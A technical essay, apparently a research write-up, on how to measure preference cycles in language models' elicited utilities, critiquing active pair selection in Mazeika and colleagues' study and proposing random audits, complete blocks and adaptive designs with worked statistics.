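The 7,700 closed triangles overlap, so they are not independent observations. If they were, the standard error for a cycle rate of 1% would be 0.11 percentage points. In a random design with 8,965 pairs among 500 items, each closed triangle shares a pair with nearly eight others on average. When every pair has been compared, each triad shares a pair with 1,491 others.

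One unusual answer can therefore create many cycles. The model that picks the last of 500 items over the first creates 498 cyclic triads with that one answer, and treating them as separate findings would badly overstate the evidence.

Resampling items is one way to allow for the overlap. The researcher draws 500 items at random, with replacement, from the original 500, and weights each closed triangle by the product of the number of times each of its three items was drawn. The researcher recomputes the cycle rate with these weights, repeats the process 1,000 times, and uses the standard deviation of the resulting rates as the standard error.

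The model that chooses at random whenever the parrot is involved has a cycle rate of 0.15% among all triads. Treating the closed triangles as independent gives a standard error of 0.04 percentage points. Resampling items gives a standard error of about 0.15 points, as large as the estimate, because 37% of the resamples leave out the parrot and contain no cycles.

The larger standard error, which comes from resampling items, is more appropriate if the claim is about a wider set of outcomes from which the 500 were sampled, because another sample might include no item like the parrot, or several. If the claim is only about these 500 outcomes, resampling items overstates the uncertainty, because the parrot is certain to be included. The uncertainty then comes from the missing pairs and the noise in the answers.

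Nutter and colleagues resample items 1,000 times for their other measure of coherence, which is how decisive a model's preferences are. They draw the same items for every model so that differences between models don't come from which items were drawn. They note that their intervals treat the adaptively chosen comparison graphs as fixed and the items as interchangeable, and don't cover variation between training runs or correct for order effects. The same limits would apply to intervals for a cycle rate.

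### When there are no cycles at all

Resampling fails if the researcher finds no cycles, because every resample also has a cycle rate of zero. The estimated standard error is then zero, which can't be right.

A simple bound is available if the researcher draws triads independently at random and asks about all three pairs in each. If the true rate of recorded cycles is r, the chance of finding none in n triads is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

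$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If no cycles are found, the 95% upper confidence bound on the cycle rate is about 3% for 100 triads, 1% for 300, and 0.3% for 1,000.

The bound applies to the population of triads that the researcher sampled from. If that population is all triads among 500 items, a 1% limit allows about 207,000 cyclic triads. This is more than enough to include every possible cycle within a small group of items, such as ten outcomes related to shutdown.

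The same rule can give a limit that is much too low for a random design, because the closed triangles share pairs. With 7,700 closed triangles, the rule gives a limit of 0.039%. Suppose a model ranks 500 items consistently, except that it reverses its preference between the first and the last, between the second and the second-last, and so on for 17 pairs. These reversals make about 8,200 triads cyclic, or 0.04%, just above the limit. If the rule were valid, the researcher would have at most a 5% chance of seeing no cycles. The actual chance is about 31%, because the design is likely to include only one of the 17 pairs and may well include none.

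## How active pair selection shifts the measured cycle rate

The calculations so far mostly assume that the researcher picks pairs at random. Mazeika and colleagues pick about 500 of their 8,965 pairs that way, and an algorithm picks nearly all the others based on the language model's earlier answers. This changes how many triangles close and which ones. As a result, the measured cycle rate can make a fairly coherent model look incoherent, or make one with many cycles look perfectly coherent.

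### How the algorithm picks pairs

The algorithm starts from a random graph in which each of the 500 outcomes has exactly two partners, which makes 500 pairs. The researcher collects twenty answers for each pair and fits a Thurstonian model. The algorithm then works in rounds:

1. For every pair that the language model hasn't compared yet, it calculates the gap between the two fitted mean utilities. It also adds up how many comparisons the two outcomes have already had.
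2. It keeps the pairs that are both among the 10% with the smallest gaps and among the 20% with the fewest comparisons.
3. It draws 500 of these pairs at random. The researcher collects answers for them and fits all the utilities again.

If the two criteria are unrelated, about 2% of the remaining pairs, or roughly 2,400, meet both. If too few do, the algorithm loosens both limits by a factor of 1.5, then fills any places still empty with random pairs. The starting graph and the default 17 rounds give 9,000 pairs in total. Mazeika and colleagues report 8,965, so the last round is presumably a little shorter.

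The first fit is very rough because each item has been compared with only two others. These comparisons form rings, usually a few separate ones, and no comparison links the utilities in one ring to those in another. The early rounds therefore include many pairs that aren't close. Later fits are better, but the range of selected pairs widens because the closest pairs leave the pool once the model has compared them. By the last round, the closest 10% of the remaining pairs extend to about the closest 16% of all pairs.

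Close pairs are preferable because each answer about them gives more information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one answer gives about the gap between two scores is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the language model picks a given item of the pair. This is 0.25 if the language model picks each item half the time and about 0.01 if it picks one of them 99% of the time, so one answer about a close pair gives about as much information as 25 answers about a very unequal one. The second criterion ensures that no outcome is neglected.

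### The reported cycle figures

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. (All of them came out before 2025.) The cycle probability fell as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a correlation of −79%. For GPT-4o and a simulated model that tosses a coin for every answer, they give exact figures:

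| Measure | GPT-4o | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence on compared pairs | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities on held-out pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Log (base 10) of the cycle probability | −1.61 | −0.484 |
| Cycle probability | 2.5% | 33% |

The "below 1%" that the paper reports for the largest models therefore doesn't hold for GPT-4o.

The average confidence for the coin toss is almost exactly what twenty tosses per pair should give (58.8%). The cycle rate of 33% is strange, though, because fair and independent choices make only 25% of triads cyclic. Chance could explain the difference if the sample was small. With 100 independent triads, a rate this high would come up about 4% of the time, and with 1,000 practically never. The treatment of ties could also explain it. Counting every violation of transitivity as a cycle, including those that involve ties, gives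 about 40% for a coin toss, so a less strict rule might give 33%. In that case, GPT-4o's 2.5% isn't simply the share of cyclic triads either. It is still only about a thirteenth of the coin-toss figure, and the comparison is meaningful as long as both numbers come from the same calculation.

It's also unclear which triads the rate describes. The paper says the researchers sampled triads at random from the preference graph and refers to Appendix C for details. But Appendix C covers robustness checks in the first version and the study's limitations in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Neither appendix describes how the researchers drew the triads, nor do the NeurIPS version's appendices on fitting, robustness and order effects.

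The sentence has at least three possible readings. Taken literally, it refers to closed triangles in the graph that the algorithm built. The researchers could also have drawn triads from all 20.7 million and collected new answers for the missing pairs. Or they could have filled in the missing answers from the fitted utilities, which would automatically lower the cycle rate. The 33% figure is evidence against this last reading, because predictions from one ranking would have pulled the coin-toss rate below 25%.

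A cycle rate measured on randomly drawn triads applies to the whole list of outcomes, but one measured only on triads where the algorithm compared all three pairs mostly describes outcomes with similar utilities.

### Near-ties turn noise into cycles

Picking close pairs completes many more triangles. If the kayak is close to the mug and the mug is close to the parrot, the kayak can't be very far from the parrot, so the third pair has a good chance of also being picked.

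Take the Bradley–Terry chooser from the previous section, which has 500 items with scores evenly spaced from 0 to 10 and no true cycles. Suppose the researcher draws the 8,965 pairs at random, but only from the closest 20% or the closest 10% of all pairs:

| Pairs drawn from | Closed triangles | Cycle rate, single answers | Cycle rate, majorities of twenty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 7,700 | 3.7% | 0.3% |
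| Closest 20% | 29,000 | 22% | 8% |
| Closest 10% | 57,000 | 24% | 18% |

The cycle rates are for closed triangles, with ties broken at random. The chooser is the same in every row, but the majority cycle rate in the last row is about sixty times the rate in the first. The number of false majority cycles rises from about 23 to about 10,000.

This happens because items in the closest 10% of pairs are at most 26 places apart, and this chooser takes the better of two such items at most 63% of the time. Twenty answers are often too few to show which one it prefers. Collecting more answers helps only slowly, and with 100 per pair the majority rate in the last row would still be about 7%.

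Mazeika and colleagues found that collecting more than twenty answers barely changed the fitted utilities. That is a good reason to stop at twenty when estimating utilities, but it doesn't show that twenty are enough to count cycles among close pairs.

Active selection also picks more tied pairs than a random design would, so the rule for handling ties matters more. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no clear preference, it tends to answer "B" in both orders, and GPT-4o tends to answer "A". Either pattern produces an exact tie. Dropping every triad that contains a tie loses about 22% of the closed triangles if 8% of the compared pairs are tied, and about 70% if a third are tied.

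The near-tie effect is probably smaller for GPT-4o than for the Bradley–Terry chooser. That chooser's recorded confidence would average about 61% on the closest 10% of pairs, while GPT-4o's averaged 90.3% across the pairs it compared. If the rate below 1% comes from the algorithm's closed triangles, it is more impressive than it looks, because the largest models would have to be very consistent even about outcomes they value almost equally. It still wouldn't show how consistent they are about outcomes they value very differently.

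### Distant reversals disappear

Reversals between distant items create far more cyclic triads than reversals between neighbours, but active selection rarely asks about distant pairs.

Take the three models from an earlier section that each follow a ranking of 500 outcomes on 92% of pairs and differ only in where they depart from it. Suppose the fitted ranking matches the true one and the researcher draws all the pairs from the closest 20% or 10%:

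| Where the model departs from its ranking | All triads, or a random design | Closest 20% | Closest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs up to 42 places apart | 1.0% | 23% | 25% |
| Scattered pairs | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Pairs at least 359 places apart | 15% | 0% | 0% |

Active pair selection reverses the order of the models' measured cycle rates. The model with the fewest cyclic triads has the highest measured rate, and the model with the most has a measured rate of zero. Ranking accuracy is 92% in all nine cells, so a researcher can't use it to detect the problem.

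The real algorithm is less extreme because its early rounds work with poor fits. Suppose the first 2,000 pairs are in effect random and the other 6,965 come from the closest 20%. The design then has about 18,000 closed triangles, more than twice the number in a random design. For the model that reverses distant pairs, only about 0.2% of these triangles are cyclic, so a researcher would report a cycle rate well below 1% even though 15% of all triads, about three million, are cyclic.

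No one has shown that any real language model behaves like this, and it would be odd for a model to prefer a coffee mug to $500,000 while ranking everything in between sensibly. Still, a cycle rate should be able to detect this kind of behavior, which is impossible if the sample contains only close pairs.

### When the answers decide which triangles close

The model's answers also influence which triads the researcher can examine, because the algorithm uses earlier answers to choose later pairs. This subtler effect would exist even if the model valued all 500 outcomes equally.

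Suppose the model has compared the kayak with the mug and the mug with the parrot. There are two kinds of result:

- **The mug wins once and loses once.** If the kayak beat the mug and the mug beat the parrot, the fit moves the kayak and the parrot apart. The algorithm becomes less likely to pick that pair.
- **The mug wins both times or loses both times.** The fit moves the kayak and the parrot in the same direction, so they stay closer together and the algorithm is more likely to pick the pair.

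The triad can be cyclic only if the mug beat one of the other items and lost to the other. If it beat both or lost to both, the triad is transitive whatever the third answer is. Active selection therefore tends to make the third comparison in triads that can't be cyclic and skip it in those that could be.

For a model that tosses coins, the two kinds of result are equally common, and closing a triad of the first kind makes it cyclic half the time. The cycle rate is therefore 25% if both kinds are equally likely to close, but 12.5% if the second kind is three times as likely to close. The 33% for Mazeika and colleagues' coin-toss model is even harder to explain if they took it from the algorithm's closed triangles, because active selection should have lowered the rate below 25%.

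The effect is strongest in the early rounds, when each outcome has only a few partners and a single comparison can change its fitted utility a lot. By the end, each outcome has about 36 partners, so one comparison changes its utility much less.

The effect also biases the simplest noise baseline, which simulates a transitive chooser's answers on the pairs that the real model compared. The algorithm picked those pairs based on the real model's answers, including its random errors, and would have picked other pairs for the simulated chooser. This selection filters out likely cycles from the real triangles but not from the simulated ones, so the baseline is too high and the real model looks more coherent than it is. Rerunning the whole algorithm for each simulated chooser, starting from a new random graph, avoids this bias.

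Another remedy is to collect twenty new answers for every compared pair after the algorithm has finished, and to count cycles only in those answers. An unlucky run of answers in an early round could then still affect which triangles are chosen, but not whether they are counted as cycles. This would require another 179,300 answers per model, and the distant pairs would still be missing.

### Reweighting and its limits

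Survey researchers have a standard correction for uneven sampling. If they interview one in ten city residents and one in a hundred villagers, they count each villager ten times as heavily. Researchers can correct for uneven sampling of triads in the same way, by weighting each closed triangle by 1/π, where π is the probability that the design would include all three of its pairs. The weighted share of closed triangles that are cyclic then estimates the cycle rate among all triads.

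Suppose the researcher has a rough ranking from an earlier study and draws half of the 8,965 pairs from the closest 20% of all pairs and half from the rest. Each close pair then has an 18% chance of being selected, and each distant pair has a 4.5% chance. The selected pairs form about 8,900 complete triangles. A triangle with three close pairs represents about 170 triads, and a triangle with three distant pairs represents about 11,000. These weights are uneven but still usable, because more than 900 of the triangles have three distant pairs.

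This works because the researcher fixed the probabilities in advance and none of them is zero. Mazeika and colleagues' algorithm meets neither condition. Its probabilities depend on the answers in earlier rounds, though they are easy to calculate within a round. If 2,400 pairs pass both criteria, each has a 500 in 2,400 chance of being selected, and every other pair has no chance. A researcher who logged these probabilities could work out the weights, but only for triads that had some chance of being closed.

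Most triads had practically no chance of closing. A triad with three distant pairs could close only if the starting graph included all three, or if the algorithm ran short of close pairs and added random ones. The expected number of closed triangles in the starting graph is only one sixth, so the graph's chance of closing any particular triad is about one in 124 million.

Reweighting can't solve this problem because it only changes how much the observed triads count. A model that follows its ranking on every pair has a true cycle rate of 0%, while the one that reverses all pairs at least 359 places apart has a true rate of 15%. If the researcher only asks about the closest 20% of pairs, the two models can give identical answers. Any calculation on those answers, weighted or not, would then give the same cycle rate for both models.

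Giving every pair a small chance of being compared isn't enough either, because the resulting estimate is unbiased but far too noisy to use. Suppose the researcher changes the algorithm to choose 10% of each round's pairs at random. Together with the starting graph, this makes about 1,350 random pairs, and every triad now has some chance of closing. But only about 13 triads with three distant pairs would close, and each would represent roughly 800,000 others. One cyclic triad among the 13 would raise the estimated cycle rate by almost four percentage points.

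### A random audit set

A simpler solution is to set aside some comparisons that the algorithm can't influence. Mazeika and colleagues already do this when they measure accuracy on held-out pairs. The tutorial *Extracting Utility Functions from LLMs* rebuilds their method for 200 lotteries, such as a 74% chance of saving someone $50 and a 26% chance of losing $1,000,000, and its code can also hold out up to 1,000 random pairs.

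Random pairs are good for measuring accuracy but not for counting cycles. A sample of 1,000 random pairs contains about 167 closed triangles if there are 200 items, but only about 11 if there are 500. The researcher could instead draw 333 random triads and ask about all three pairs in each, which takes about the same number of comparisons. This gives an unbiased estimate of the cycle rate among all triads, however the algorithm chose the other pairs. If none of the 333 is cyclic, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.9%.

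Held-out pairs can still reveal distant reversals when combined with the pairs that the algorithm chose, which form long chains of close comparisons from the top of the ranking to the bottom. If the model prefers each outcome in such a chain to the next, but prefers the last outcome to the first in a held-out comparison, the chain and the held-out pair form a cycle.

For the model that reverses pairs at least 359 places apart, about 80 of 1,000 held-out pairs would complete a cycle of this kind. If each step covers at most 53 places, the limit for the closest 20% of pairs, the chain has at least seven steps and the cycle at least eight items. Moon's bound implies that there are at least six cyclic triads among the items in any such cycle, though the researcher may not have seen any of them.

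The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices mispredicted 8% of the held-out pairs. Plotting these errors against the gap in fitted utility would show how many involve outcomes that are far apart. Mazeika and colleagues already have the data for this plot, which would be more informative than the cycle rate they report.

### What the algorithm is for

Mazeika and colleagues built the algorithm to estimate utilities from few comparisons, so it would be unfair to judge it as a cycle detector. They needed 500 means and 500 variances for each of 23 models, and comparing $500,000 with a coffee mug adds very little to those estimates if the model's answer is already obvious.

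They state that the algorithm is more accurate than random selection with the same number of comparisons, and refer to the appendix that describes it. That appendix doesn't give the comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The claim is plausible, at least for outcomes with similar utilities. There is less to gain for distant pairs, since a random design would usually get their order right too.

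GPT-4o's fitted utilities also stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, changed the wording, replaced the labels "A" and "B", or put the questions after long software engineering logs. When they changed the temperature, the correlations stayed above 0.99.

These checks make it hard to dismiss the utilities as accidents of one prompt. But they aren't evidence against cycles, because each compares one fitted ranking with another. If GPT-4o preferred the kayak to the mug, the mug to the parrot and the parrot to the kayak in all seven languages, the fit would treat the cycle the same way each time, and the correlations would be just as high.

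The problem arises when researchers also use these comparisons to measure the cycle rate. Mazeika and colleagues present the falling cycle rate as evidence that preferences become more coherent as models grow. A larger model may have fewer cycles, but it may also just be more decisive about close pairs, which alone would lower the measured rate in a sample full of them. The paper finds that confidence does rise with capability, with a correlation of 87% in the NeurIPS version. The falling cycle rate is therefore not independent evidence of coherence unless the triads came from outside the algorithm's sample or the rate fell by more than the rise in confidence can explain.

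### Decisiveness as a measure of coherence

Nutter and colleagues use the same approach to measure whether further training damages a model's preferences. They train models on invented documents to make the models believe something false or pick up a new behaviour, such as promoting themselves. The usual method is to train the finished chat model directly. Their alternative, grafting, is to train an earlier version of the model, from before it learned to act as an assistant, and then add the resulting change in weights to the finished model.

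They collect preferences over 500 items, fit a Thurstonian model and calculate what they call μ-decisiveness. It is the average over pairs of

$$|2P(x \text{ over } y) - 1|$$

where P is the fitted choice probability. It is 0 if the fit predicts 50% for every pair and 1 if it predicts certainty for every pair. Multiplied by 100, their results after training on the documents are:

| Model | Before training | Direct training | Grafting |
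|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

The first two rows are averages over four trained behaviours, and the last is a single training run. Both methods make preferences less decisive, but grafting does so to a lesser extent in all three models. This result is meaningful because further training may legitimately change what a model prefers, and the measure doesn't penalise such a change if the new preferences are equally strong.

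Nutter and colleagues describe the drop in decisiveness as a loss of preference coherence, which is a stronger claim than the measure supports. A model that is indifferent between all 500 items has perfectly transitive preferences, but its decisiveness is 0. Decisiveness is also 0 for a model with only three items that form a perfect cycle, if the fit gives them equal utilities and equal noise. A fall in decisiveness alone therefore can't show whether the model has become more indifferent, noisier, more biased toward one position or more cyclic.

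High decisiveness doesn't rule out cycles either. In the earlier example, 51 of 500 outcomes form three blocks that beat one another in a circle, which affects only 867 of the 124,750 pairs. Even if the fit predicts 50% instead of certainty for all 867, decisiveness falls by 0.7 points. Across the four behaviours that the researchers trained into Qwen3-14B, decisiveness after direct training had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so nobody would notice a 0.7-point drop.

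The model that reverses distant pairs would do even better. If the fit is based on close pairs, it would predict near certainty for most pairs and miss the reversals, so decisiveness would be close to 100 even though 15% of triads are cyclic. Nutter and colleagues' other measure, the expected cycle rate, would also miss these cycles. It would be close to zero because they average it over triads of neighbours in the fitted ranking, where this model makes no mistakes.

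## Designs that close more triangles for the same budget

The most efficient way to close triangles is to choose a set of items and ask about every pair in it. Such a set is a complete block. A block of k items has k(k − 1)/2 pairs and k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6 triads, and all of its triads are closed. Dividing triads by pairs gives the yield:

$$\frac{k-2}{3} \text{ closed triangles per pair}$$

A block of three items yields one triangle from three pairs, or a third of a triangle per pair. A block of ten yields 2.7 per pair, and a block of 134 yields 44. The 8,965 random pairs among 500 items yield 0.86, slightly less than blocks of five would.

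Larger blocks close more triads per comparison because each pair in a block of k items belongs to k − 2 triads within the block. This is also a weakness, since one odd answer can turn as many as k − 2 triads cyclic.

### Four ways to spend the same budget

Suppose a researcher has 500 items and can afford about as many pairs as Mazeika and colleagues compared. Here are four designs that ignore the model's answers when choosing pairs:

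- **Random graph.** The researcher draws 8,965 pairs at random.
- **Separate triads.** The researcher draws 2,988 triads at random and asks about all three pairs in each.
- **Blocks of ten.** The researcher shuffles the 500 items, cuts the list into 50 blocks of ten, then shuffles again and repeats. The budget covers 199 blocks, so nearly every item appears in four.
- **One block.** The researcher draws 134 items at random and asks about every pair among them.

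| Design | Items covered | Closed triangles | Others sharing a pair with each triangle | Standard error, scattered reversals | Standard error, one random item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 500 | 7,700 | 8 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Separate triads | 500 | 2,988 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Blocks of ten | 500 | 23,880 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| One block | 134 | 392,084 | 393 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The standard errors are in percentage points and assume that the researcher has enough answers to get every majority right. They are for two models from earlier sections. One reverses 8% of pairs at random and has a cycle rate of 7.4%. The other ranks 499 items consistently but chooses at random in any pair that includes the parrot, which gives a cycle rate of 0.15%.

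With scattered reversals, the one block has 131 times as many closed triangles as the separate triads, but its standard error is only about a third smaller. Both designs compare about 9,000 pairs, and the block uses each pair in many more triangles. Its 392,084 triangles contain only 8,778 independent loops. A block of ten has 36 independent loops, so the 199 small blocks have about 7,200 in total, not far short of the large block.

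For the model with the random parrot, the one block is the worst design. It leaves out the parrot 73% of the time and then finds no cycles. When it includes the parrot, it gives a cycle rate of about 0.56%, nearly four times the true rate. Blocks of ten do best because the shuffling guarantees that the parrot appears in three or four of them. If the researcher drew each block independently, about nine items would appear in no block, others would appear in eight or more, and the standard error would more than double.

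All four designs estimate the cycle rate among all 20.7 million triads, because every triad has the same chance of being closed. The single block also gives the rate among its own 134 items, with uncertainty only from noisy answers. If the researcher picks those items because they are interesting, the result applies only to them.

The separate triads are better than the table suggests. Their pairs form a graph almost as dense as the random one, so they close about 6,900 further triangles by chance. A researcher who was going to draw random pairs could draw random triads instead and close more triangles in total.

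Separate triads also give the strongest conclusion when no cycles are found. By the 3/n rule, finding none in 2,988 triads puts the 95% upper limit on the cycle rate at 0.10%. For blocks of ten items, the rule applies to independently drawn blocks, not to the triads within them. If 199 such blocks contain no cycles, the 95% upper limit on the share of all possible blocks that contain one is about 1.5%. At most a third of the triads in a block of ten can be cyclic, so the limit on the cycle rate is about 0.5%. A single block of 134 items without cycles shows much less. If nine items each formed cycles with half of all the pairs of other items, about 2.7% of all triads would be cyclic, yet the block would miss all nine items about 6% of the time.

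None of these designs is good at finding cycles within a group of ten outcomes, such as the shutdown group described earlier. Even if the group has as many cyclic triads as possible, the blocks of ten have less than a 5% chance of showing one, and the single block has about a 30% chance. Asking about all 45 of the group's pairs directly is still better.

### Why random blocks work

*Polynomial Property Testing* (2025) uses polling to introduce property testing, the study of how to check a large object by looking at a small part of it. The sample size a poll needs depends on the error the pollster will accept, not on the size of the population, so a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a country of 300 million as in one of three million.

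Bender and Ron (2002), in *Testing Properties of Directed Graphs*, studied how many queries an algorithm needs to distinguish a graph with no cycles from one that is far from cycle-free. They represent the graph as a table with a row and a column for every item, where each entry records whether the row item beats the column item. A graph's distance from cycle-free is the share of entries that would have to change to remove every cycle. A list of 500 items has 250,000 entries but only 124,750 pairs, and deleting one answer changes one entry. A distance of 5% therefore means that removing every cycle would require deleting at least 12,500 answers, about 10% of all pairs.

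The algorithm can query any pair. It accepts every graph without cycles and rejects each graph at distance ε or more with probability at least 2/3. It needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors, a bound that doesn't include the number of items.

The algorithm is just a random complete block. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Sublinear Algorithms* lecture slides describe it as picking random points and checking for a cycle among them, and they sketch why it works. In the language of preferences, the argument has two steps:

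1. Build a ranking from the bottom by repeatedly removing the item that beats the fewest remaining items. If each removed item beats fewer than εN of the others still there, the finished ranking contradicts fewer than εN² answers, so the distance is below ε. If the distance is at least ε, the process must therefore get stuck at a group in which every item beats at least εN others in the group.
2. Draw a random block. If it is large enough, it probably contains some items from this group, and each of them probably beats another one in the block. As in topological sorting, following these wins from item to item must then lead to a cycle.

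For a block of s items, the chance that the second step fails is at most s(1 − ε)^(s−1) + (1 − ε)^s. With 134 items and a distance ε of 5%, that chance is at most 15%, so the block would contain a cycle at least 85% of the time, whether the full list has 500 items or five million.

The guarantee covers only inconsistency that is spread widely enough to give a large distance. In the circle of 51 outcomes described earlier, reversing 289 answers would remove every cycle, so the distance is about 0.12%. At that distance, 1/ε² is about 750,000, six times the number of pairs on the whole list.

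#### Sparse graphs

The number of queries needed grows with the number of items, N, if the algorithm can't query any pair. In the sparse version of the problem, each item has at most d outgoing edges, which point to the items it beats, and the algorithm can only look these up one item at a time. The distance measure also differs. A graph is ε-far from having no cycles if at least εdN edges would have to be deleted to remove them all.

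Bender and Ron proved that any such algorithm needs at least on the order of N^(1/3) lookups. *Introduction to Testing Graph Properties* adds that this bound holds even if the algorithm can also look up which items beat a given one. Producing an actual cycle takes more lookups, and Chen, Randolph and colleagues (2019) raised the lower bound for that task from √N to about N^(5/9) in *A Lower Bound on Cycle-Finding in Sparse Digraphs*. The √N bound comes from the birthday paradox. With far fewer than √N lookups, nearly every lookup can lead to an item that the algorithm hasn't seen before, so the edges it finds don't form a cycle.

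The newest lower bound is close to the number of lookups needed to read the whole graph. *Near-Linear Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity* (Czumaj, Peng and Wang, 2026) shows that for every fixed η between 0 and 1, there is a distance from acyclicity at which an algorithm that can look up edges in only one direction needs at least on the order of N^(1−η) lookups. This holds even if the algorithm may reject a graph on statistical evidence without finding a cycle. It remains open whether, for every fixed distance, some algorithm needs only a vanishing fraction of N lookups.

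Despite these results, cycles are easy to find in a finished set of comparisons. A researcher with 8,965 recorded majorities can run a topological sort on them. The researcher can also ask a language model about any pair, an advantage the sparse algorithms lack. A design that only uses pairs chosen for another purpose gives up this advantage.

The two distance measures also shouldn't be mixed. At most half of the 8,965 answers can contradict the best ranking, so if the missing pairs count as empty entries in the table, the distance can't exceed 1.8%. Even a model that answered at random would look close to consistent by that measure.

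Both versions assume that every answer is correct. With a noisy chooser, the researcher needs to tell a few cycles from many, which is called tolerant testing. When an algorithm can query any pair, *Introduction to Testing Graph Properties* reports a theorem by Fischer and Newman that implies the distance itself can also be estimated at a cost independent of N, although this cost may be much higher. In sparse graphs, Yoshida (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity in the Unidirectional Bounded-Degree Model*, proves that tolerant testing takes a number of lookups proportional to N. (The same paper claims two bounds for the ordinary problem, but Czumaj and colleagues could not verify the proofs.)

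### Asking for the missing third side

The designs so far fix the pairs in advance. A researcher who only wants to find cycles can do better by using the model's earlier answers to choose the next pair. Suppose the model has picked the kayak over the mug and the mug over the parrot, but has not compared the kayak with the parrot. These two answers form a two-step path, and one more question will show whether the triad is cyclic. A random design with 8,965 pairs leaves about 100,000 such paths open.

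This approach skips triads that the first two answers have already made transitive. It also favours cyclic triads. In a cyclic triad, every item beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the triad contains three two-step paths. A transitive triad contains only one, through its middle item. If the cycle rate among all triads is r and the researcher closes paths at random, the share of closed paths that turn out to be cyclic is

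$$q = \frac{3r}{1+2r}$$

A cycle rate of 1% gives a q of 2.9%. The researcher would find one cyclic triad for every 34 extra questions, compared with one for every 300 pairs in separate random triads.

Reporting the 2.9% as the cycle rate would overstate the true rate of 1% nearly threefold. In this simple case, inverting the formula gives r = q/(3 − 2q), which recovers the true rate. The correction requires a random starting graph and a random choice among the open paths.

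Paths with two strong known preferences are a sensible place to start. If both are 80%, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the kayak will beat the parrot 94% of the time. The parrot would almost never win a majority of twenty answers by chance, so if it did, that would be good evidence of a real cycle. If both are 55%, the model predicts only 60% for the kayak, and the parrot would win a majority of twenty answers by chance about 13% of the time.

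But the correction fails when the researcher chooses strong paths, and the error can go in either direction. The model that chooses at random between items up to 42 places apart, and makes no other mistakes, has a true cycle rate of 1.0%. On strong paths the two outer items are always far apart, so the researcher would find no cycles. For the model that reverses all pairs at least 359 places apart, the true rate is 15%, and even closing paths at random would give 35%. Reweighting can't fix this if the researcher always takes the strongest path, because most paths then have no chance of being chosen.

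Adaptive closing is therefore useful for finding cyclic triads and exploring around them. After finding one, the researcher can ask about every pair among its items and their neighbours in the ranking, which could show whether the triad is isolated or part of a larger group like the circle of 51.

### An audit fixed in advance

A researcher who wants both utilities and a cycle rate can combine active selection with the random audit described earlier. With 10% of the budget set aside for the audit, the protocol could look like this:

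1. Before collecting any answers, draw 299 triads at random from all 20.7 million and record the list. Also record how ties will be handled and how many answers each pair will get.
2. Spend the remaining 8,068 pairs on active selection to estimate the utilities. Keep the audit answers out of this fit.
3. Ask about all 897 pairs in the audit triads, 20 times each, with ten answers in each order. If active selection has already asked about one of these pairs, ask again.
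4. Count the cyclic triads in the audit answers and compare the count with a noise baseline for the same triads.

If none of the 299 triads is cyclic, the 95% upper limit on the cycle rate is about 1%. Three cyclic triads would give an estimate of 1.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. An audit of this size can therefore distinguish a rate of 1% from 7%, but not from 2%.

The 897 audit pairs can also be held out to measure the accuracy of the fitted utilities. After both measurements, the researcher can add the audit answers to a final fit, so the utilities lose almost no accuracy.

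Active selection can run before or after the audit, as long as its results don't influence which triads the audit includes. Fixing the list of triads in advance makes this easy to check. It also prevents a researcher who sees a few cycles from drawing another sample or extending the audit until the rate looks low.

Complete blocks would be a poor choice for such a small audit if the aim is a firm upper limit on the cycle rate. Twenty blocks of ten items require 900 pairs and contain 2,400 triads. If the cycles are scattered, the standard error is about a third smaller than with 299 separate triads. But if none of the twenty independent blocks contains a cycle, we can only conclude that fewer than 14% of such blocks contain one, which puts the upper limit on the cycle rate at 4.6%.

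### Dividing the audit by topic or utility gap

Most questions in a random audit compare unrelated outcomes. Suppose the 500 outcomes fall into 20 topics of 25 each. Only 46,000 triads, or 0.22%, lie within a single topic, so 299 random triads would probably include at most one of these. A researcher who cares about coherence within topics needs to sample those triads separately.

For example, the researcher could draw 150 triads from within topics and 149 from the rest. If neither sample contains a cycle, the upper limit is about 2% for each kind of triad. To estimate the overall rate, the researcher weights the two rates by their shares of all triads, 0.22% and 99.78%. The within-topic rate then hardly affects the total, so reporting both rates is more informative than reporting the weighted average alone.

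A random sample would also include few triads with small utility gaps. All three items are within 53 places of one another in the ranking in only 3.1% of triads, so a random sample of 299 would include about nine of these close triads. Drawing 100 close triads and 199 others would show whether cycles are mostly near-ties. If 20 of the 100 close triads were cyclic and none of the others were, the estimated overall rate would be 0.6%, and the researcher would know that nearly all of the cycles came from close triads. The same overall rate would be much more surprising if the cycles came from triads with wider gaps.

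To divide triads by utility gap, the researcher needs a ranking. The researcher can use the ranking from active selection even if it is imperfect. Its errors only put some triads in the wrong group, which doesn't bias the weighted estimate as long as the researcher samples triads at random within each group, weights each group by its true size and collects new answers.

### More answers or more triads

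The audit above uses 17,940 answers. The researcher could use the same number to test fewer triads with more answers per pair, or more triads with fewer answers per pair. The best choice depends on which cycle rate the researcher wants to estimate.

More triads are better for estimating the expected cycle rate, which includes cycles from random variation between answers. Three fresh answers already give an unbiased estimate for their triad, and extra answers only make that estimate more precise. Two answers per pair, one in each order, would allow 2,990 triads.

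Majority cycles need more answers, because noise creates false ones. Take the Bradley–Terry chooser with 500 items and scores evenly spaced from 0 to 10, which has no true majority cycles:

| Answers per pair | Triads | Upper limit if none is cyclic | False cycles expected | Chance of no false cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 598 | 0.5% | 3.6 | 3% |
| 20 | 299 | 1.0% | 0.9 | 41% |
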